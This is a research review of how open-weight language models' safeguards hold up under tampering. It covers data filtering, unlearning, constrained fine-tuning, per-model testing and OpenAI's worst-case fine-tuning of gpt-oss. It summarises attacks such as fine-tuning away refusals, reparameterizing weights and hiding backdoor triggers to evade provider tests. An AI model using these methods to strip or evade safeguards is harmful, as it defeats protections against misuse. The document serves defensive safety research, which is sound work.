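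In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They built a two-stage filter for biology related to weapons. For the first stage, a large language model extracted a list of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers on such topics. Any document with at least two of these terms went to the second stage, where a small classifier judged the whole text.

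The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted everything the list flagged, about 8% of documents in the main corpus and 9% in the more scientific text used at the end of training. The weak version used the classifier on that final portion and deleted 5% of it. In a test set, the list caught 98% of the target documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were targets, so the strong filter also deleted a lot of ordinary biology.

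Running both stages on the whole corpus took less than 1% as many arithmetic operations as training a model. But it took a day and a half on 80 processors, which is nearly a fifth of the 15,600 processor-hours needed for one training run.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can score 46% on the WMDP biology questions without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. Random guessing scores 25%. To measure the result better, they dropped the 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a *cloze* version, in which the model never sees the options side by side and has to give the correct one the highest probability. Random guessing still scores 25% on both new versions.

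| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Both filters brought the cloze score close to chance and changed general ability by less than two points on average. But even the unfiltered model scored only 53% on the full biology test, compared with 72% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A more capable model might infer more from the biology that remains after filtering.

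O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for two passes over a collection of papers on the filtered topics, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training better than models protected by *circuit breaking*, which trains small adapters to scramble the activations on hazardous text. When they instead fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles for the same length of time, the filtered models' biology scores didn't rise, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The Wikipedia result is more useful to a developer worried about accidents, and the inequality gives a reason to expect it to hold for other data that lack the hazardous facts.

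The attack took only 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could easily train for longer. They expect good data to be the bottleneck, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. That figure may not reflect an attacker's costs. The papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public database, so the expense was in selecting them, but truly dangerous information may be much harder to find.

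Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about paper abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made it much harder to get answers this way, but no combination of defences held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with the question. This matters less for users who can find and understand the right passage themselves, but a model might help a novice understand or apply it.

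### A challenge to the comparison

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models only as released. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues tested whether the filtered model's slower recovery persists after a reparameterization that leaves its outputs unchanged. They fine-tuned the unfiltered and strongly filtered models on 1,173 WMDP biology questions for 293 steps and held out another 100 for testing. They ran each version three times, changing only the order of the training questions. The table gives averages, except for the number of steps to reach 60% on the training questions, which is a median.

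| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on the 100 test questions | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, reparameterized | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, reparameterized to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The reparameterized filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the training questions. A different reparameterization made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered model.

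In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues infer that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance after accounting for parameterization. They are more cautious in their later discussion, where they restrict the result to these runs and this training budget. They present it as a limit on what information removal alone can certify, not as a judgment about whether filtering is useful.

The cautious version fits the evidence better. Accuracy on the training questions partly measures how quickly a model memorizes answers the attacker supplies, which filtering was unlikely to prevent. On the test questions, reparameterization cut the unfiltered model's lead from about 15 points to 6. With only 100 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 5 points, so it isn't clear whether any real lead remains.

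Some of the filtered model's improvement may also come from learning to exploit shortcuts rather than learning biology. Rosati and colleagues used the full set of questions, including those that models can answer from the options alone, and training on more than a thousand questions from this set could teach a model to do that. They also used only one learning rate, and a better one might have sped up the filtered model's learning just as much without reparameterization.

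The experiment still weakens the claim that filtering makes a model slow to retrain. A stronger test would repeat the 10,000-step attack on reparameterized models and score them on the cloze questions. O'Brien and colleagues had apparently not published a reply by early December 2026.

### Adding suppression to filtering

Filtering looks much weaker by another measure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to a billion weights. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needs to make a filtered model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. For the largest model, the attacker needed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of twenty journal articles.

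This is far fewer than the 305 million tokens in the Deep Ignorance attack, but the two tests measure different things. Predicting medical prose depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can probably learn from a few articles, while answering exam questions requires specific facts.

Glarou and Jaggi then combined filtering with suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table compares this with other methods for models with a billion weights.

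| Method | Medical text needed to catch up | Multiple of filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Filtering, then RMU after training | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 |
| Filtering individual medical words | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens | 20.4 |

Suppression's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from a factor of 3 at 113 million weights to a factor of 20 at a billion, although the largest model used a gentler setting. Suppression had little effect on performance on general text but did some extra damage to knowledge of biology, the subject closest to the removed material that the developers wanted to keep.

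These results complicate the contrast between absent and suppressed knowledge. A model repeatedly trained away from medicine took longer to learn it than one trained on less medical text. The delay is still short for an attacker with suitable texts, since 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

Filters also miss some hazardous documents, which can teach the model what the developer meant to leave out. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a method that confines what the model learns from hazardous text to a designated set of weights, which the developer can then remove. In its experiments, little knowledge from undetected documents leaked into the remaining weights. The method also balanced removing hazardous knowledge and keeping other knowledge better than filtering did, though training used more compute.

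### Deleting knowledge from a finished model

A developer who has already trained a model must retrain it from scratch to filter its data. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for an alternative that takes less compute by studying which classifiers resisted relearning after unlearning. The best predictor was how far unlearning had moved the weights from their original values. Methods that acted only on outputs or activations changed the weights little, and fine-tuning easily reversed their effect.

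They therefore designed methods that move the weights further from their original values. One adds random noise to every weight, then trains on the retained examples to repair the damage. Another trains on the retained examples while rewarding distance from the original weights. Both made models much more resistant to relearning than earlier methods did. Adding TAR to an unlearned classifier gave no extra resistance.

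The standard unlearning run lasted 100 passes through the data, compared with 300 for the original training. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images. The models were small classifiers that had to forget 500 unusual images, a much more clearly defined task than forgetting a subject such as virology. A large distance between the original and unlearned weights doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone, because a reparameterization can move the weights a long way without removing anything.

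Lee and colleagues also damage the weights and then repair them, but they use an unlearned model as the teacher. Their experiment with Korean had shown that a new network can copy a model's behaviour without acquiring its hidden abilities, so they first apply ordinary unlearning and then distil the result into a randomly initialized network.

Starting from random weights costs a lot of compute, so their main method, UNDO, starts from partly damaged ones:

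$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets what fraction of each old weight to discard. At $\alpha=0.6$, for example, 40% of each old weight remains. The damaged network then learns to imitate the undamaged unlearned model. Raising $\alpha$ slowed relearning but increased the compute needed for repair.

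In tests on small models trained on two languages or on arithmetic, models treated with UNDO at its strongest settings resisted relearning about as well as models retrained on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60–80% of the compute of retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data. For a model like those in Deep Ignorance, that much compute would be between 9,400 and 12,500 processor-hours. Filtering before training takes much less compute, so UNDO makes most sense for a model that already exists, or for a developer who already planned to distil the model into a smaller one.

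The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues shrank every weight by a quarter, added no noise, and repaired the model using text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. UNDO slowed the return of WMDP knowledge under the strongest of seven attacks, but MMLU accuracy fell by about 5 points, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the short repair, which is plausible but untested at that scale. The outcome also depends on the teacher, since a network that imitates a poorly unlearned model will copy whatever hazardous knowledge still shows in that model's outputs.

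### Why refusal is a harder target

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge because precise facts come from a small share of the training documents. But willingness to answer a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular document, because a model can learn it from ordinary conversations in which people ask for things and get them. No developer would filter those out.

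They tested this idea on two chat models with 1.7 billion weights, one of which other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After 1,218 steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, versions of the filtered model were only slightly more resistant than versions of the unfiltered one. The filtered versions were also easier to mislead with prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. Larger models may behave differently.

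Restoring deleted knowledge can take far more information than removing refusals. To restore 1,000 unrelated facts, each with four equally likely possibilities, an attacker has to supply 2,000 bits. Switching a model from refusing to complying could take as little as one bit, because the model can already do both. This is consistent with the finding by Qi and colleagues that ten examples were enough to remove refusals.

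Distillation faces the same problem. A new network can learn its teacher's refusals, but it also learns to follow ordinary instructions, and a few fine-tuning examples may be enough to make it follow harmful ones too. Lee and colleagues tested distillation on languages, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge, but not on refusal.

Removing knowledge can still limit harm when refusals fail, because a model that complies can't supply facts it lacks. This helps most when the harm depends on scarce technical information. It does little against harassment or fraud, which mostly require the same writing skills as ordinary correspondence.

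## What providers can assure by controlling fine-tuning or testing its worst outcome

Removing knowledge from a model does little to preserve its refusals, but a provider that runs the fine-tuning itself has more options. It can cap the learning rate, alter each update or reject the finished model. Customers never hold the weights, so they can't reparameterize the model before fine-tuning.

### Limiting how far the weights move

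Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, prove a bound for a provider that keeps the weights close to those of the safe model. They start from a set of safety prompts with ideal responses. The *safety gap* $G$ is the model's average loss on those responses minus the lowest loss any model could achieve. If $\theta_s$ are the safe weights and the fine-tuned weights $\theta$ stay within a distance $e$ of them, then

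$$G(\theta)\ \le\ L\,e+G(\theta_s).$$

Here $L$ is a limit on how much the safety loss can change per unit of distance between the safe weights and any point in the permitted region. With $L=2$, $e=0.05$ and an original gap of 0.02, the gap after fine-tuning is at most $2\times0.05+0.02=0.12$.

We can convert the gap in log-probability into a refusal rate, which is easier to interpret. If the ideal response is always a refusal, a model with gap $G$ refuses these prompts at an average rate of at least $\exp(-G)$. The guaranteed rate therefore falls from 98% to 89%, although the true rate may be much higher.

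Like any guarantee based on distance, the bound holds for every dataset and optimizer, even under the curvature-driven drift that defeats defences based on the initial gradient. The provider can enforce the distance limit by shrinking the total weight change back to length $e$ whenever training exceeds it.

But nobody knows $L$ for a large model. Chen and colleagues assume that it exists and don't estimate it. $L$ depends on the worst direction among billions, which random sampling will rarely find.

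*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) estimates $L$ for GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, fine-tuned through LoRA matrices that hold 147,456 numbers. The paper calculates $L$ from small trial changes and multiplies the result by five as a margin for error, which gives 0.168. All 50 test changes within the resulting limit were safe, but only in the sense that the model predicted ordinary text reasonably well. The guarantee also depends on 0.168 being a true upper bound on $L$.

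A factor of five can be far too small. Suppose the safety loss has a slope of 1 in one of those 147,456 directions and is flat in all the others. The slope measured in a random trial direction would typically be about 1/384, or 0.0026. Five times that is 0.013, which is still 77 times too low. Fine-tuning on a customer's data could move the weights straight along the steep direction.

Even a correct $L$ may allow little training. As estimated earlier, one step of full fine-tuning at a common learning rate moves a model with seven billion weights a distance of about 1.7, so a distance limit of 0.05 would stop the run 3% of the way through its first step. For ten such steps in the same direction to add no more than 0.1 to the gap, $L$ would have to be below about 0.006.

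The limit also restricts what the customer's model can learn. The loss on the new task can fall by at most $e$ times its steepest slope. If that slope is 4 and $e$ is 0.05, training can reduce the loss by no more than 0.2, however much data the customer supplies.

### Adding safety data to the customer's data

Chen and colleagues also analyse a provider that does not restrict how the weights change but adds a safety loss, multiplied by $\lambda$, to the customer's loss. They bound the safety gap by a term proportional to $1/\lambda$, plus terms for any mismatch between the added safety data and the data that originally made the model safe. A provider that trained the model itself can remove the mismatch by reusing the original data. The proof needs a lower limit on the log-probabilities, but the paper assumes only an upper limit, which always holds.

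In this analysis, performance on the customer's task drops by at most $\lambda$ times the disagreement between the two datasets on prompts that appear in both. Mathematics problems and requests for help with a crime share no prompts, so the predicted drop is zero. The analysis assumes that the network can represent any combination of the two behaviours and that training finds the best one.

Chen and colleagues compared the approaches on Llama-2-7B, penalizing the weights' distance from their starting values instead of strictly limiting it. The penalty reduced task performance more than adding the original data did. However, their "safety" data were general instructions from the public Orca dataset, so the experiment measures how well a model retains earlier training, not whether it still refuses harmful requests.

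Both approaches control an average, which can look good even if the model becomes much less safe on a few prompts. An average rise of 0.1 in the safety loss could come from a rise of 10 on 1% of prompts, which would make the ideal refusals to those prompts about 22,000 times less likely. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting the share of prompts on which safety gets worse by more than a set amount. It reports that in experiments this led to fewer such regressions and better fine-tuning performance than methods that weight or constrain the average.

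### Restricting the direction of each update

A provider could instead let the weights move a long way, but only in directions that don't affect safety. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a clear version. The provider runs the safe model on a set of harmful prompts that it refuses, and records the inputs to a given layer as the columns of a matrix $X$. During fine-tuning, it removes from each update $\Delta W$ whatever would change the layer's output on those inputs, so that

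$$\Delta W\,X=0.$$

Suppose every recorded input is $(1,0)$ and one row of the update is $(a,b)$. The projection changes the row to $(0,b)$, which doesn't affect the layer's output for the recorded prompts. But a reworded request might produce the input $(0.8,0.6)$, and the output would then change by $0.6b$. The protection is exact only for the recorded inputs, and only while earlier layers still produce them. Recording more prompts covers more requests but leaves fewer directions in which fine-tuning can change the layer.

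*RefusalGuard* estimates which directions in the model's internal activations carry refusal, then penalizes, rather than forbids, changes to the activations along those directions. In tests on two models, this reduced successful attacks more than the other methods tested.

These methods work well only if the directions that matter for safety are mostly different from those that matter for other tasks. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* tested this on five Llama and Qwen models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay along the main directions of the original safety training. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together, whereas harmfulness should have fallen much more if those directions were specific to safety. Removing the safety directions reduced mathematical ability faster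 than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

The internal activations overlapped too. Activations for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with those for mathematics problems. This is strong evidence against a clean linear separation, but a partial separation could still be useful.

### Freezing weights in new coordinates

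Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, argue that expressing the weights in a different basis improves the separation. Their method, WSR-Tune, runs the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals and finds the main directions of the activations entering each layer. It then rewrites the weight matrix $W$ as $\widetilde W=WU$, where the columns of $U$ are those directions, so each number in $\widetilde W$ controls how the layer responds along one direction. The method freezes the 10% of these numbers that most affect the safety loss when changed, and trains the rest on the customer's data.

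The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on school mathematics. Attack success is the average over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak prompt.

| Method | Attack success | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Lisa (alternates safety and task training, penalizes distance) | 10.0% | 14.4% |
| AsFT (penalizes movement away from a safety direction) | 5.3% | 19.7% |
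| SafeDelta (edits the finished update) | 5.6% | 19.8% |
| Freezing 10% of the original weights by the same rule | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Lisa, AsFT and SafeDelta lost at least half the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning achieved. Kim and colleagues chose the settings for these methods, and gentler settings might have lost less. Qwen2.5-7B learned the mathematics slightly better with Lisa than with ordinary fine-tuning, so the loss of accuracy also depends on the model.

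WSR-Tune gave a much better balance, but most of its benefit came from choosing which numbers to freeze. WSR-Tune removed 13.9 points, and freezing the original weights by the same rule removed 11.6. The new coordinates account for the other 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

Even that small difference may be partly noise. In another test, Kim and colleagues reordered the rows of $\widetilde W$ and reversed the signs of some. These changes shouldn't affect which weights the method protects or how the model trains, apart from rounding errors, yet attack success was 8.4% instead of 6.9%. Since the main comparisons use one random seed, a 2.3-point gain is weak evidence for the new coordinates.

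Kim and colleagues say that their measurements don't imply complete separation. The frozen directions carried 53% of the activation strength (measured by squared length) on new safety examples and 36% on mathematics problems, compared with 32% and 29% in the original coordinates.

On other models, attack success fell from 10.0% to 1.4% for Llama-2-13B-Chat, where accuracy also rose, but only from 5.4% to 5.0% for Gemma-2-9B. WSR-Tune has no bound like Chen and colleagues' because the unfrozen weights can change by any amount.

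The main tests used harmless data, but Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with harmful data in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They copied the safe model's internal state into a damaged model one layer at a time to find how deep in the network refusal could be recovered. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning. With 100 harmful examples, refusal still fell almost to zero in all six models, because training changed the later layers instead.

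Freezing did help when harmful data were rare. On Llama-3.1-8B, the frozen model still refused 74–92% of harmful requests after training on data that were 5% harmful, and it learned the intended task. When 15% of the data were harmful, it refused only 8–14%. A provider could use this method to protect a customer whose dataset contains a few harmful examples by accident, but not to stop someone who chooses how many to include.

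### Testing each finished model

A provider that evaluates each customer's fine-tuned model before deployment, as Microsoft does, can make a claim about that one set of weights instead of predicting the effects of every possible fine-tuning run.

If a model refuses all of 300 randomly chosen harmful prompts, we can be 95% confident that it complies with fewer than 1% of prompts from the same source. A different source could give a very different result. For example, Kim and colleagues tested a Llama-2-7B-Chat model tuned with SN-Tune, a method that freezes neurons thought to matter for safety. The model complied with none of the plain harmful requests, but a jailbreak method that rewrites requests to be more persuasive succeeded 45% of the time.

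A model's safety also depends on how the customer runs it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, which users can set to answer at once or write out its reasoning first. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size; the largest increase was from 31.7% to 40.8%. The weights were the same in both modes, so a provider that tested only one mode would miss the difference. The written reasoning can also contain harmful help even when the model refuses in its final answer.

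The scoring method can also change the result. Lee and colleagues compared a refusal detector with a separate model that judged whether answers were unsafe. The two methods gave different results for 9,653 of 91,090 responses. In most of these, the judge rated the response safe even though it wasn't an explicit refusal. A provider that counts refusals will therefore reject some harmless models, while one that relies on the judge may approve models that no longer refuse clearly.

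A customer could evade tests by training the model to misbehave only when a secret phrase appears. A provider that doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to find it by sampling ordinary prompts. Testing therefore gives more assurance against accidental failures than against ones a customer has deliberately hidden.

A pass also applies only to the weights tested. Latif and colleagues followed OLMo 3, an open-weight model with published intermediate versions, through its later training. On one set of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers rose from 4.8% after instruction training to 9.8% in the final version. A provider that lets customers continue training an approved model needs to test it again afterward.

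If a model fails, the provider may be able to repair it. Latif and colleagues reduced unsafe output in a small reasoning model using only 30 training prompts. To protect the model's mathematical ability, they pulled its weights back towards their starting values during training. They used the same AI judge for training and evaluation, so part of the improvement could come from the model learning that judge's preferences.

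### Estimating the worst outcome for released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't enforce a distance limit, restrict updates or test every modified copy. But it can test a worst case before release, as OpenAI did for its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) removed the refusals of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and measured how dangerous the result was. If a model can't cause serious harm even after this treatment, the case for releasing it doesn't depend on its refusals lasting.

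Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs, cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without reducing general ability.

For biology, they continued training with web browsing and specialist datasets. They compared the result mainly with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" capability threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

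The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse than o3 on the other three. On four external tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight competitor. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Training on 264 cybersecurity puzzles brought little improvement. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole operation, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which specialist training didn't fix.

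According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either area. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

### How far a worst-case test can be trusted

A "worst-case" test gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because someone else might find a better method. The results support release only if the measured capability is far enough below the danger threshold to leave room for such improvements. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools basic. They also didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training, though an attacker might.

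They did find indirect evidence that some of the data reduction had little effect. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction, did about equally well on biology tests. If halving the data made little difference, restoring the missing half might not help an attacker much either. This doesn't contradict the success of O'Brien and colleagues' much stricter filter.

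The estimate also becomes less reliable over time, because attackers can fine-tune the released weights with training methods, tools and data that didn't exist in August 2025. A developer can repeat the test later, but can't recall the model if the result is worse.

Part of the case for release rested on *marginal risk*, the danger added beyond that of models people could already download. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated the risk from competing models and overestimated the marginal risk of gpt-oss. But they warn that such comparisons can hide a gradual rise. If each of ten releases scores two points higher than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small increase even though the total increase is 20 points, so developers also need an absolute limit.

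Outside reviewers had limited access to OpenAI's reasoning about such a limit. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, clear criteria for High capability, only partly addressed. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them. Readers can therefore see the fine-tuned model's scores, but not how close they came to the level at which OpenAI would have refused to release the model.

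### Releasing a model in stages

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recommends routinely testing modified versions of a model when assessing an open release. The tests would cover fine-tuning and other changes, such as deleting weights, merging the model with another or storing its weights at lower precision. The paper also calls for developers to publish their methods and results.

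Such tests are rare. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025. Only the gpt-oss report described tests on deliberately modified versions. None described a staged release or training to resist tampering, although developers may have done some of this work without reporting it.

In a staged release, a developer widens access gradually before publishing the weights. It might start with a small group of testers, then let outsiders fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. At that stage, the developer can see what people try to build and how the model's safety changes, and can still withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer would normally not block harmful data at this stage, because the aim is to learn what people will do once they have the weights.

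Other intermediate stages are less practical. A developer could publish most of the layers and keep the rest on its servers, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and sending data back and forth slows the model. Encryption that lets users run a model without reading its weights currently works only for models with tens of millions of weights. Tying a model to approved hardware would require specialized equipment that many users don't have.

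A trial period will reveal accidental damage more reliably than deliberate misuse. Ordinary customers have good reason to use the fine-tuning service as soon as it opens, and their results would show which common tasks weaken refusal. Someone planning an attack can avoid observation by waiting for the weights. The developer therefore still needs to run its own worst-case test before releasing the weights, because it can't withdraw the model afterward. The larger gpt-oss model had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.
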